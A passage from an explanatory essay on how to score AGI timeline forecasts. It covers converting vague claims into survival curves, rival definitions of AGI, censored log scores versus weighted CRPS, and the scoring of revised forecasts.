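The two ranges don't overlap in either outcome, so the judge can say who did better without knowing what either speaker meant. For other pairs of forecasts, the ranges will often overlap. A forecaster who had said "10 percent within five years" would score 0.01 if AGI hadn't come, which is inside the sceptic's range, so the judge couldn't rank those two.

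The judge still chooses the limits on the set, and one who thinks "decades" could mean fifteen years will get a wider range. But a reader who knows the limits can change them and repeat the calculation, which nobody can do with an impression that a pundit was "basically right".

### "Not in my lifetime"

"In my lifetime" is less vague than "decades away" because it sets a deadline, the speaker's death, that statisticians know a good deal about. In December 2026 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow used the phrase about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine", he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes the answer is no, but he doesn't expect to see a proof because it would have to show that every possible efficient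 algorithm fails, and nobody has a good approach to that.

Fortnow was 63. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* applies the death rates of 2023 to 100,000 hypothetical men. At 63, 81,473 of them are still alive, with an average of 19.6 years left, and half of these survivors die before about 83 and a half. As a first approximation, Fortnow therefore predicted no proof by the end of 2046.

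A more exact conversion accounts for every possible lifespan. For each future year, the judge multiplies the chance that a proof comes in that year by the chance that Fortnow is still alive to see it, then adds up the results to get the probability that he is wrong. Fortnow gave no figure for this probability, so the judge has to choose one. If "I won't" means 90 percent sure, the sum must equal 10 percent, which requires a constant hazard of 0.55 percent a year. If it means 95 percent sure, the hazard is 0.26 percent a year. This choice matters much more than the life table, since treating his remaining life as exactly twenty years would only change the 0.55 percent to 0.53.

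The sentence implies a higher hazard if Fortnow repeats it with the same confidence when he is older. A man of 40 has nearly 39 years left on average, so at 40 he would have implied a hazard about half as high as he does now. Fortnow says that his beliefs about the problem haven't wavered for many years. If so, he should be more confident now that he won't see a proof, because he has less time left.

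A reader called Patrick raised a different difficulty in the comments. He argued that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow is in effect confident that people wouldn't have found a proof in hundreds of years. The dispute is over whether to count calendar years or research effort, a choice Davidson also faced. If AI made research ten times as fast, twenty calendar years would contain two hundred years of research at the old pace, and Fortnow's 0.55 percent per calendar year would mean only about 0.05 percent per year of research. Fortnow could accept that lower rate. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to foresee AI finding proofs itself, but he still thinks this problem needs techniques that AI won't invent on its own. On that view, more research of the present kind adds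 little to the hazard.

The method also assumes that the event and the speaker's death are independent. They may not be for AGI, since an AI that advanced medicine quickly might extend the speaker's life.

### Deciding that the event has happened

The curves so far can be scored only if the judge can tell when the event has happened. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have not agreed on a test either.

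The obvious remedy is to write down criteria. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system that could do at least eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Anyone can check such a list, but it also has to specify the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the testers' standard set-up, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Whether Astra met a criterion of "90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore depend on a detail that few people would think to write down. The criteria also have to specify whether one system must pass every test. AGI Society notes that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, came from a more capable internal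 model, not Astra.

A forecaster can instead name a person to judge whether AGI has arrived. In 2022 a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave this a 1 percent chance, while experts in the field gave it 9 percent. The question is easy to resolve because it needs only a statement from Bostrom. In September 2025 he said that the world appeared to be "on the track towards" AGI, which implies that he didn't think it had arrived (Al-Sibai 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

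But a forecast about Bostrom's opinion differs slightly from a forecast about AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of existing by 2030. If it does exist, the forecaster thinks Bostrom has an 80 percent chance of saying so, and if it doesn't, a 1 percent chance of saying so by mistake. The forecaster should then put the chance that Bostrom says AGI exists at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 8.9 percent. The correction is small here, but it grows if Bostrom is slow to make up his mind, stops commenting, or uses the term in an unusual way.

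A panel's forecast depends less on any one person. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the same institute, regularly asks several hundred experts and forecasters about AI. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panelists would at that point choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 percent. The institute reported this in 2025 as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

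A reader objected that the panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost sure that the candidate will win. A second critic considered a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so this panelist's best answer is the average expected share, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. If the institute used absolute error instead, the best answer would be the median share, 20 percent. The same panelist could therefore correctly answer 23, 36 or 20 percent, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

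The institute's researchers replied that people may still disagree in 2030 about which description came true, while anyone can count votes. That is a good reason for asking about the panel, but not for reporting the answers as probabilities of progress. By December 2025 the institute had changed the wording, and its report now says the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

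The criticism holds for anyone who wants a hazard from such a question, because a share of votes can't supply one. The institute could get one by asking, for each of several years, how likely it is that more than half of the panel will say in that year that the event has happened. The event time would then be the first year with such a majority.

### Uncertain dates and rival definitions

If a panel votes every two years, and a majority says no in year 10 and yes in year 12, the judge knows only that AGI arrived between the two votes. The judge can still compute a log score, because the forecaster gave that interval a probability, S(10) − S(12). On the Weibull curve for Nora's first two figures, this is 0.763 − 0.707, or 0.056, and the penalty is −ln 0.056 = 2.9. The straight-line method gives the same penalty.

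Widening the interval always lowers the penalty. If the judge knew only that AGI had come between years 5 and 20, Nora's penalty would be −ln 0.4, or 0.9. Everyone therefore has to be scored on the same interval, or the comparison will favor whoever's judge was most uncertain. If a yes-or-no forecast has its deadline inside the interval, the judge doesn't know the outcome and should leave the forecast unscored.

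The interval may start before anyone notices. Brockman suggested that people might eventually decide that AGI was created around the time of Astra's release. If they do, scores that assumed AGI did not exist at the end of 2026 will need correcting.

Disagreement about the definition needs different treatment because it involves two events, each with its own date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and full AGI as covering the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his 65 percent forecast for minimal AGI before 2028 comes with almost no chance of full AGI by then. If 2027 ends with minimal but not full AGI, the correct Brier score for that forecast is 0.12. A judge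 who used the definition of full AGI would wrongly score it 0.42.

When the speaker gave no definition, the judge should score the claim under each plausible one and publish all the results. *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions every year and counts one as correct only if all its conditions come true. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, observes that the AGI prediction has no conditions to check. On Huang's view, AGI had already arrived when Benaich published the prediction in October 2026. LEAP's definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, and Lee reports that the panel's median date for that is 2050.

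The choice of milestone can change a forecast date by far more than forecasters disagree with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor. High-level machine intelligence meant unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

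A judge who needs a single score can average the penalties under two definitions, using weights chosen in advance. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who knows the weights does best by stating the weighted average of their two probabilities. With equal weights, someone who gave 65 percent to one event and 2 percent to the other should say about 34 percent. This method is fair only for forecasts made after the weights are announced, because earlier forecasters could not have taken them into account.

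### Putting words in the speaker's mouth

A speaker can object that the judge chose the curve. Fortnow never mentioned 0.55 percent a year, and Son may not have had any probabilities in mind.

The complaint is fair for some conversions. Boys Who Cried AI's *Shane Legg*, an entry on a website that tracks AI predictions, records Legg's 2011 forecast as predicting human-level AI in 2018 and marks it incorrect because that year passed without it. Yet the entry also quotes Legg saying that his modal estimate was around 2025. He had given arrival by 2018 only a 10 percent chance, which gives him a Brier score of 0.01 for that date.

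A published rule would have prevented this mistake, or at least exposed it. Before calculating any scores, the judge should state how to turn each kind of remark into a curve, and should apply the same rule to optimists and sceptics. The score then measures what the words committed the speaker to under that rule, not the speaker's private beliefs, which nobody can check.

When the rule allows more than one curve for a vague statement, the judge should say that the speaker did worse than someone else only if even the speaker's best-scoring curve did worse. The judge should say that the speaker did better only if even the worst-scoring curve did better, since otherwise speakers would be rewarded for being vague. This protects Son from an unfair reading without giving him an advantage over people who gave numbers.

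The judge should also invite speakers to correct the curve. A speaker who replaces it before the outcome is known has made a better forecast than the judge could make for them. *AI 2027* added its note about the modal year more than a year before the end of 2027, so that correction qualifies. A correction made after the deadline should count for much less, because it may be another case of "off on timing". The judge should accept it only with a record of what the speaker thought beforehand. Gasarch's correction is an exception because it made his record worse.

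## Scoring a forecast before the event has happened

Two forecasters, A and B, give survival curves for AGI, A with a constant hazard of 10 percent a year and B with one of 2 percent. Five years later there is no AGI. A judge who scores the forecasts on this evaluation date, τ, can't compare them with the event time, which may remain unknown for decades. The judge knows only that the event had not happened by τ. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Medical researchers often face it because their studies end while many patients are still alive. They have invented many ways to score forecasts despite it, but several popular ones can favor the wrong forecaster.

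### The censored log score

If AGI hasn't arrived by τ, the outcome to be scored is that τ came without it. The forecaster gave that a probability of S(τ), so the log score is

−ln S(τ) = Λ(τ).

If AGI arrives at some time t before τ, the forecaster gave that moment a probability density of f(t) = λ(t)S(t), and the penalty is

−ln f(t) = Λ(t) − ln λ(t).

These two formulas make up the censored log score. Each year without the event adds the hazard the forecaster stated for that year to their penalty. When the event happens, the yearly additions stop and the penalty gets one final term, −ln λ(t), which is lower if the forecaster stated a higher hazard for that moment.

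A's penalty grows by 0.10 in each year without AGI and B's grows by 0.02, so after five years A has 0.50, B has 0.10, and B is ahead. If AGI then arrives at year 6, A's total is 0.60 − ln 0.10 = 2.90 and B's is 0.12 − ln 0.02 = 4.03, so A wins. The arrival adds ln 5, or 1.61, less to A's penalty than to B's because A's hazard was five times as high. A loses 0.08 to B in each year without AGI, so it would take 1.61/0.08 years, or about 20, to cancel that advantage. A therefore wins if AGI arrives before about year 20, even though A trails B until it arrives.

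The penalty for a period in which the event does not happen depends on the hazard stated for that period, not on the median. The three forecasters all gave a median of twenty years, but if the event did not happen in the first five years, the penalty would be 0.17 for the one with a constant hazard, 0.04 for the one with a rising hazard and 0.22 for the one with a falling hazard.

Forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by stating a hazard they don't believe. Suppose someone believes in a constant hazard q but states h. They expect F(τ)/q years to pass before AGI arrives or the evaluation date is reached, whichever comes first, and each of those years adds h to the penalty. If AGI arrives by the evaluation date, which they believe has probability F(τ), −ln h is also added. The expected penalty is therefore F(τ) × (h/q − ln h), which is smallest when h equals q. The next table gives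 the expected penalty over five years for someone who believes the hazard is 10 percent.

| Stated hazard | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.62 |
| 5% | 1.38 |
| 10% (honest) | 1.30 |
| 20% | 1.42 |

*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for curves of any shape. The proof splits the forecast into two parts, whether the event will happen by τ and, if so, when. The censored log score is the sum of the log scores for the two parts. An honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty for each part, so it also minimizes the expected total.

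The size of the final penalty depends on the unit of time. If the judge counted in months instead of years, A's hazard would be 0.83 percent and B's 0.17 percent, and both final penalties would rise by ln 12, or about 2.5. The gap between A and B would stay the same. Scores are therefore meaningful only for comparing forecasters on the same event, and A's jump from 0.50 to 2.90 when AGI arrives doesn't mean that the arrival counted against A.

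Forecasters who think AGI may never come need no special treatment. As Taggart and colleagues point out, the calculation uses only the part of the curve up to τ, so it doesn't matter whether the rest of the probability is on later dates or on "never". But if a forecaster gives probability c to AGI never arriving, the cumulative hazard can't exceed −ln c, which limits the forecaster's total penalty while AGI hasn't arrived. If c is 10 percent, the limit is 2.3.

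### Adding up Brier scores

A survival curve also gives the probability F(s) that the event will have happened by each date s. The judge can compute a Brier score for every date up to τ and add up the scores. The score at date s is F(s)² if the event hasn't happened by then and (1 − F(s))² if it has. The total is a threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which can weight some dates more than others. Here every date up to τ has a weight of 1, and every later date has a weight of 0.

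A gave AGI a 10, 18, 26, 33 and 39 percent chance of arriving by the end of years 1 to 5, respectively. If AGI doesn't arrive in those years, A's Brier scores are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.15, for a total of 0.37. Averaging the daily scores within each year, instead of using only the year-end scores, lowers A's total to 0.29. B's total is 0.015. The next table compares the two scores.

| Outcome | Log score, A | Log score, B | Weighted CRPS, A | Weighted CRPS, B |
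|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by year 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.015 |
| No AGI by year 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.12 |
| AGI at year 6, scored at year 10 | 2.90 | 4.03 | 1.30 | 2.93 |

Under the log score, an arrival at year 6 puts A ahead at once. Under the weighted CRPS, B is still ahead on the day AGI arrives, by 0.03 to 0.47, because every date so far has been a date without AGI. B then starts to incur large penalties because it gave a low probability to AGI arriving by then, and A overtakes it about eleven months later. If the judge evaluates at year 10, A wins only for arrivals before about year 8. With later evaluation dates, that limit rises toward year 24.

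A judge who uses the weighted CRPS must therefore fix the evaluation date in advance and keep to it. If the final scoring takes place on the day AGI arrives, forecasters aren't penalized for expecting it too late, so the best forecast is that AGI will never come, whatever the forecaster believes. The log score doesn't have this problem, because nothing that happens after AGI arrives changes it.

### Choosing between the two scores

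*Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) calls the log score "hypersensitive" because the loss is extremely high when an event happens at a time to which the forecaster gave a low density. It argues that this makes models too cautious, with forecasts too spread out for a doctor to use. The next table compares B with two sceptics who are more confident than B. In all three cases, the event arrives at year 6 and the judge scores the forecast at year 10.

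| Stated hazard | Log score | Weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year (B) | 4.03 | 2.93 |
| 0.1% a year | 6.91 | 3.94 |
| Zero | infinite | 4.00 |

One chance in a thousand a year and no chance at all get almost the same weighted CRPS, but their log scores are infinitely far apart. This is harsh but has some logic, since someone who gives an event a probability of zero has said that no evidence could make them expect it. But people often say "zero" loosely, and one infinite penalty makes any average that includes it infinite. The same problem arises when someone is certain that an event will happen. David Patterson gave "zero chance" to 2026 ending without AGI. If it does, his log score will be infinite, while his weighted CRPS will grow by only one point a year from then on.

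The log score also needs a density, which few forecasters give. Under the straight-line method, Nora's hazard jumps from 2.1 to 3.9 percent at year 5. Her penalty would be 3.97 if AGI arrived just before then and 3.34 if it arrived just after. On the Weibull curve, it would be 3.66 in either case. These differences come only from how the judge draws the curve. The weighted CRPS hardly changes from just before year 5 to just after, because it uses the curve's height and not its slope.

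Scoring the probability of the whole year of arrival, as a judge would with the interval between two panel votes, stops anyone from gaining a huge advantage by piling probability on a single day. For an arrival in year 6, this gives 2.85 for A and 4.02 for B, almost the same as before. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) give similar advice to medical researchers in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, which is to use the same fine grid of dates for every model and pay attention to the ranking, not the size of the scores.

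The two scores also treat near misses differently. Suppose two forecasters give AGI the same chance at every date up to the end of year 6, including 5 percent for year 6 itself, and have 85 percent left over. The first spreads the remainder over the next two years, and the second puts it all after year 40. If AGI arrives at the end of year 6, both have a log score of 3.0 for that year. Under the weighted CRPS at year 10, the four years after the arrival add a penalty of 0.48 for the first forecaster and 2.89 for the second. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) describes the log score as the only proper score for continuous quantities that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, and counts this in its favor because it seems unreasonable for other features of a forecast to matter. For a policymaker, though, a forecast of year 8 would have been far more useful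 than one of year 40.

Differences in the log score, however, have a clear meaning. After five quiet years A trails B by 0.40, so the quiet years were exp(0.40), or 1.5, times as likely on B's curve as on A's. A Bayesian needs that ratio to update. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that a test based on the censored log score is the Neyman–Pearson test, the most powerful way to decide between two fixed hypotheses. The weighted CRPS has no such interpretation, although its unit, years, is easier to explain.

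The log score is better when forecasters have stated their own curves in some detail. The weighted CRPS is safer when the judge drew the curves from one or two numbers, or when a forecaster gave a probability of zero. If the two scores rank the forecasters differently, the judge should publish both.

### Leaving out what hasn't happened

The most tempting shortcut is to score only the predictions whose events have happened. Taggart and colleagues tested this in their simulation of 10,000 products. Each product's time to failure was the sum of three random parts, which averaged three months, two months and one month. They compared five forecasters, including Hannah and Penny, the pair whom the improper linear score had ranked in the wrong order:

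- Lucy knows only how failure times are distributed overall.
- Muli also knows how long the first part lasted for each product.
- Hannah knows the first two parts and correctly assumes that the third averages a month.
- Penny knows what Hannah knows but assumes that the third part averages half a month.
- Omar knows it too but assumes three months.

A sound method must therefore put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy. The table gives the average scores.

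| Method | Hannah | Penny | Omar | Muli | Lucy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by month 4 only, ordinary CRPS | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 | 0.841 | 1.749 |
| All products at month 6, weighted CRPS | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 0.627 |
| All products at month 12, weighted CRPS | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 | 0.920 | 1.339 |
| All products at month 6, censored log score | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 | 1.140 | 1.475 |
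| All products at month 12, censored log score | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 | 1.827 | 2.243 |

About 21 percent of the products had failed by month 4. When the judge scored only those products, Penny beat Hannah, even though Penny's forecasts were wrong by design. Scoring only early failures favors a forecaster who always expects early failure. When the judge scored every product, at either month 6 or month 12, Hannah came first under both scores.

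The same bias would affect a list of AI milestones. Suppose A and B gave their usual hazards for each of 1,000 independent milestones, and B is exactly right. By year 5, about 95 of the milestones have happened. On those 95, A's average log score is 2.55 and B's is 3.96, so A seems to be a much better forecaster. But B scores better on all 1,000, with an average of 0.47 to A's 0.69. Collecting only forecasts of things AI can now do, and leaving out forecasts of things it still can't, favors people who expected everything soon.

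Pretending that the event happened on the evaluation date is no better. If the forecast were scored after five years, someone who believes in a hazard of 2 percent would get the best expected log score by stating 21 percent.

A subtler mistake is to fill in the missing part of the outcome from the forecast itself. Hiroki Yanagisawa's *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) contains scores that are proper if the judge weights the unfinished cases by the true distribution of event times. Nobody knows that distribution, so a judge might use each forecaster's own curve instead. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, by Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), tested this in simulations with four patterns of censoring and five forecasts, one of which was the true distribution. The true distribution always ranked first when the scores used the true weights, but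 when the weights came from the forecasters' own curves, some scores ranked it second and others ranked it last. A judge of AI timelines would make this mistake by calculating each forecaster's expected final score from that forecaster's own remaining predictions, which would reward forecasters simply for being sure about the future.

Judges can also go wrong by considering only the order of events. Medical researchers do this with the C-index, which is the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 92 papers on survival analysis and found that about 72 percent used measures that didn't fit their stated aims, most often some form of the C-index. Doubling every predicted time to an event leaves the C-index unchanged, so a forecaster who listed ten AI milestones in the right order but put each one twice as far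 away as it was would get a perfect score. In an example by Rindt and colleagues, a false forecast scored 0.749 on a version of this index, where higher is better, while the true distribution scored only 0.541.

### Medians, means and changing the date

Many forecasters give only a median. Taggart and colleagues show that a judge can score a median, or any other percentile, before the event has happened. If the forecast date or the outcome date is later than τ, the judge replaces it with τ. The penalty for a median is then half the gap between the two dates. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is nine tenths of the gap if the forecast was too early and one tenth if it was too late.

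A's median is 6.9 years and B's is 34.7. If AGI hasn't arrived by year 10, A's penalty is half the 3.1 years between its median and year 10, or 1.5, and B's is zero. If AGI arrived at year 6, A's penalty is 0.5 and B's is 2.0. B's penalties would be the same if its median were 300 years, because the judge counts both medians as "after year 10". A judge in 2030 therefore can't distinguish a median of 2045 from one of 2100.

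A mean arrival date can't be scored in this way. Suppose two people each give AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over those years. The first spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly over the following two years, and the second over the following twenty. Their means are 6.2 and 8.0 years. Both forecasts give the same probability to anything a judge could observe by year 10, so a formula that made 6.2 the best answer for the first person would also make it the best answer for the second, whose mean is 8.0. Taggart and colleagues use this argument to prove that no scoring formula can work for means. Also, anyone who gives a probability above zero to AGI never arriving has an infinite mean.

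Even when every date is known, scoring a forecast by how many years it was off works for medians but not for means. In the simulation, Penny scored better than Hannah when they gave means (0.706 to 0.729) but worse when they gave medians (0.754 to 0.686). Taggart and colleagues also cite a proof that no scoring formula makes the most likely date the best answer, which is another reason not to score *AI 2027* on the year in its title.

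Rankings can also change with the evaluation date. On the weighted CRPS, Omar was ahead of Muli at month 6 but behind him at month 12, while on the log score Omar stayed ahead throughout. Omar knew more about each product, which helped him recognize those close to failure, but he predicted failure too late for the rest. He did better on dates up to about six and a half months, and Muli did better after about seven. Neither CRPS ranking is more correct than the other, since someone planning for the first six months should have relied on Omar's forecasts and someone planning for the whole year on Muli's.

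AI forecasters may differ in the same way. One who follows the laboratories closely may forecast the next three years well but the next thirty poorly. A judge who chooses τ after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner. Announcing several evaluation dates at the start and publishing the scores for all of them prevents this. A plot of the average Brier score at each date shows more, because the weighted CRPS is the area under this curve up to τ. Hannah's curve was the lowest at every date.

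The weighted CRPS also works on real forecasts of events that usually don't happen within the forecast period. Taggart and colleagues used it to compare two Australian systems that forecast when a river will first pass a flood level within the next week. On more than 81 percent of the 665 occasions, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level in that time. The systems' average scores were 3.3 and 3.7 hours, a statistically significant difference. With hundreds of forecasts, it can be possible to distinguish two forecasters even when the event rarely happens, but this is much harder with a single event such as AGI.

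### The dispute over which scores are proper

Avati and colleagues wanted to use the CRPS on the records of more than three million patients, of whom only about 2.6 percent had a recorded date of death. Their "survival-CRPS" scores forecasts for patients who have died with the ordinary CRPS, which covers all dates. For the other patients, it adds up F(s)² until the last date they were known to be alive. In 2018 they called this score proper on the grounds that it is a special case of the threshold-weighted CRPS.

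Rindt and colleagues proved that the survival-CRPS isn't proper. If the event happens before τ, the score also penalizes any doubt that it would have happened by dates after τ. If the event doesn't happen before τ, the score ignores those later dates. Doubt about them can therefore only worsen the score, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain that the event will have happened by τ. The weighted CRPS avoids this problem because it ignores dates after τ in both cases.

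The error can be large. Suppose the hazard of AGI is 2 percent, as B says. Over five years B's expected survival-CRPS is 2.17 and A's is 0.57, so the score favors the forecaster who is wrong. In the 10 percent of cases in which AGI arrives within five years, the score penalizes B's uncertainty about decades that are still in the future when the forecast is judged. The weighted CRPS gives the right order, 0.23 for B and 0.40 for A. Taggart and colleagues found the same fault in their simulation, where the survival-CRPS at month 2 put Penny ahead of Hannah, by 0.005 to 0.007.

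Rindt and colleagues also rejected the integrated Brier score, the usual choice in medicine. Like the weighted CRPS, it adds up Brier scores over time, but it gives extra weight to patients who stayed in the study, to stand in for those who left. The weights are right only if leaving is unrelated to a patient's characteristics. If sicker patients leave sooner, for instance, a false forecast can score better than the true one. This criticism doesn't apply when nobody leaves before τ, because every weight is then 1 and the integrated Brier score equals the weighted CRPS.

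Zobolas and colleagues found a case in which the log score fails as well. Some patients may never have the event, and in the mathematical model some may also never reach an end of observation. Patients for whom neither happens produce no record and are left out of the average. The remaining cases make the event look more common than it is, so both the log score and the Brier score can favor forecasts with too little chance of survival. AGI may also never arrive, but the problem occurs only if cases stay open forever without being counted. A judge can avoid it by recording every pending forecast as "not by τ" on the evaluation date.

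In June 2026, Jonkers and colleagues gave a general recipe that explains which scores work. Before scoring a forecast, the judge censors it in the same way as the outcome, merging all dates after τ and "never" into a single result, "not by τ". The forecast then gives a probability to everything the judge could observe, so the judge can apply any proper score to it. The recipe turns the ordinary log score into the censored log score and the CRPS into the weighted CRPS. The survival-CRPS doesn't follow the recipe, because it censors the outcome but not the forecast.

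### One evaluation date for everyone

Most of the difficulties in this dispute come from patients leaving studies at different times and for different reasons. Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reasons: those unrelated to the patient's health, such as moving away; those the researchers have recorded, such as the grade of a tumor; and those nobody recorded that also affect how long the patient lives. The data generally can't show which kind applies, so researchers have to assume one and estimate how likely each patient was to leave.

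Almost none of this applies to AI timelines. The judge picks one date for scoring every AGI forecast, and whether AGI has arrived by then is the same for all of them. Jonkers and colleagues note that when the date is fixed by design, the judge can apply the score without weights and the independence assumption holds automatically.

This holds only if the scoring date was fixed beforehand. A judge who always scored just before the release of a promising new model would omit the months when AGI was most likely, which would favor B. Events that prevent AGI, such as a ban, need separate treatment because they can also end the wait for reasons related to how close AGI was.

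Whichever score is used, it can test a forecast only up to the evaluation date. Jonkers and colleagues give the example of a study that follows patients for two years, which can't test a five-year forecast without extrapolating.

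## Scoring forecasts that are revised

A and B each gave one survival curve and did not revise it. Real forecasters change their minds, so a judge often has several dated versions, or vintages, of one person's forecast of the same event. The judge has to decide which vintages to score, and for how long.

### Frozen and live scores

"How good was this forecast?" and "How good is this forecaster?" need different scores. To answer the question about the forecast, the judge freezes it and goes on scoring it as if its author had never published another. To answer the one about the forecaster, the judge charges each vintage only for the time it was in force, from its publication until the next one replaced it. With the censored log score, this live penalty is a sum of hazards:

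Λ₁(v₁ to v₂) + Λ₂(v₂ to v₃) + … + Λₖ(vₖ to τ).

Vintage i was published on date vᵢ, and Λᵢ(a to b) is its hazard integrated from a to b. If the event happens at time t, the sum of these terms stops at t and the judge adds −ln λₖ(t), where k is the vintage in force at t.

Suppose that after two years A cuts its hazard from 10 to 5 percent a year. After five years without AGI, the penalty is 0.50 for A's original forecast, but A's live penalty is 0.20 + 0.15, or 0.35. If AGI then arrives at year 6, the original forecast ends with a penalty of 2.90 and the live penalty is 0.40 − ln 0.05, or 3.40. The revision reduced A's penalty by 0.20 over the four years before AGI arrived, then added 0.69 when it did. A's original forecast therefore scored better than A's live record, and readers couldn't see this if a judge published only one of the two scores.

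In 1984 the statistician A. P. Dawid put the idea behind live scoring into a general form, which he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". His prequential principle is that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts someone actually issued and on what then happened, not on how they arrived at the forecasts or what they would have forecast if events had gone differently. The live penalty meets this condition. For a run of quiet years, it is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities that successive vintages gave to each stretch passing without the event, so a judge can calculate it without knowing why any vintage replaced the one before.

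Live scoring ignores what a forecast says about later years if the forecaster revises it before those years arrive. A forecaster could announce every January that AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving this year and a 90 percent chance of arriving within three. After ten years without AGI, the live penalty would be 0.20, the same as B's, because only the first year of each vintage was ever in force. The frozen forecast from January of year 1 would already have a penalty of 2.3 by the end of year 3. A judge can detect this pattern by scoring every vintage over the same period, say three years, and averaging the results. Each of this forecaster's vintages would then receive a penalty of 2.3, and each of B's would receive 0.06. Vintages a year apart share two of their three years, so ten of them carry much less information than ten separate forecasts.

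The last vintage should stay in force until its author replaces it. Otherwise a forecaster could stop the penalty by falling silent.

### Time and news

A forecast can change over time even if the forecaster keeps the same hazard function. Suppose a forecaster assumes a constant hazard and a median arrival date five years away. The hazard is then ln 2/5, or 13.9 percent a year. After one year without arrival, the chance of arrival by the original median date falls from 50 percent to 1 − exp(−4 × 0.139), or 43 percent, and the median date becomes a year later. If the hazard instead rises linearly from zero, with the same initial median, a year without arrival lowers the chance only to 49 percent and makes the median date about five weeks later.

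Comparing hazards separates the effect of passing time from the effect of new information. The hazard for 2030 already assumes that the event hasn't happened before then, so it doesn't change merely because 2027 passes without the event. If a new vintage of the forecast has the same hazard as the old one at every future date, only time has passed, and the frozen and live scores are equal. If the hazards differ, the forecaster has learned something or changed method.

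The fall from 50 to 43 percent is consistent with rational belief. A forecaster's current probability for a fixed claim should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Here there is a 12.9 percent chance that the event happens within the year, which would raise the probability to 100 percent, and an 87.1 percent chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 42.6 percent. The weighted average is still 50 percent, because the likely small decline offsets the less likely jump to 100 percent.

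The rule applies to a claim with a fixed deadline, such as "AGI by the end of 2030". It doesn't apply to "AGI within five years", whose deadline moves, or to a median date.

### Too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test that doesn't require judging how strong the evidence was. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the stated probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in π. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over the life of a question equals the uncertainty at the start.

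For example, the probability of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin starts at 1/4, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, and the movement is 5/16 either way. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

A forecaster who swings back and forth without becoming surer moves too much. For a claim that starts at 50 percent, a rational forecaster's expected movement is 0.25, and the chance of exceeding 2.69 is at most 5 percent. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper also applies the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty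 were about equal.

Too little movement in the forecast on a single question does not prove that the forecaster is updating too little. One of Augenblick and Rabin's examples is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, which is equally likely every day. His chance of winning rises slightly each day he avoids one, and if he lasts until the election, the total movement is tiny. The probability of "no AGI by 2030" behaves the same way under a constant hazard if AGI does not arrive.

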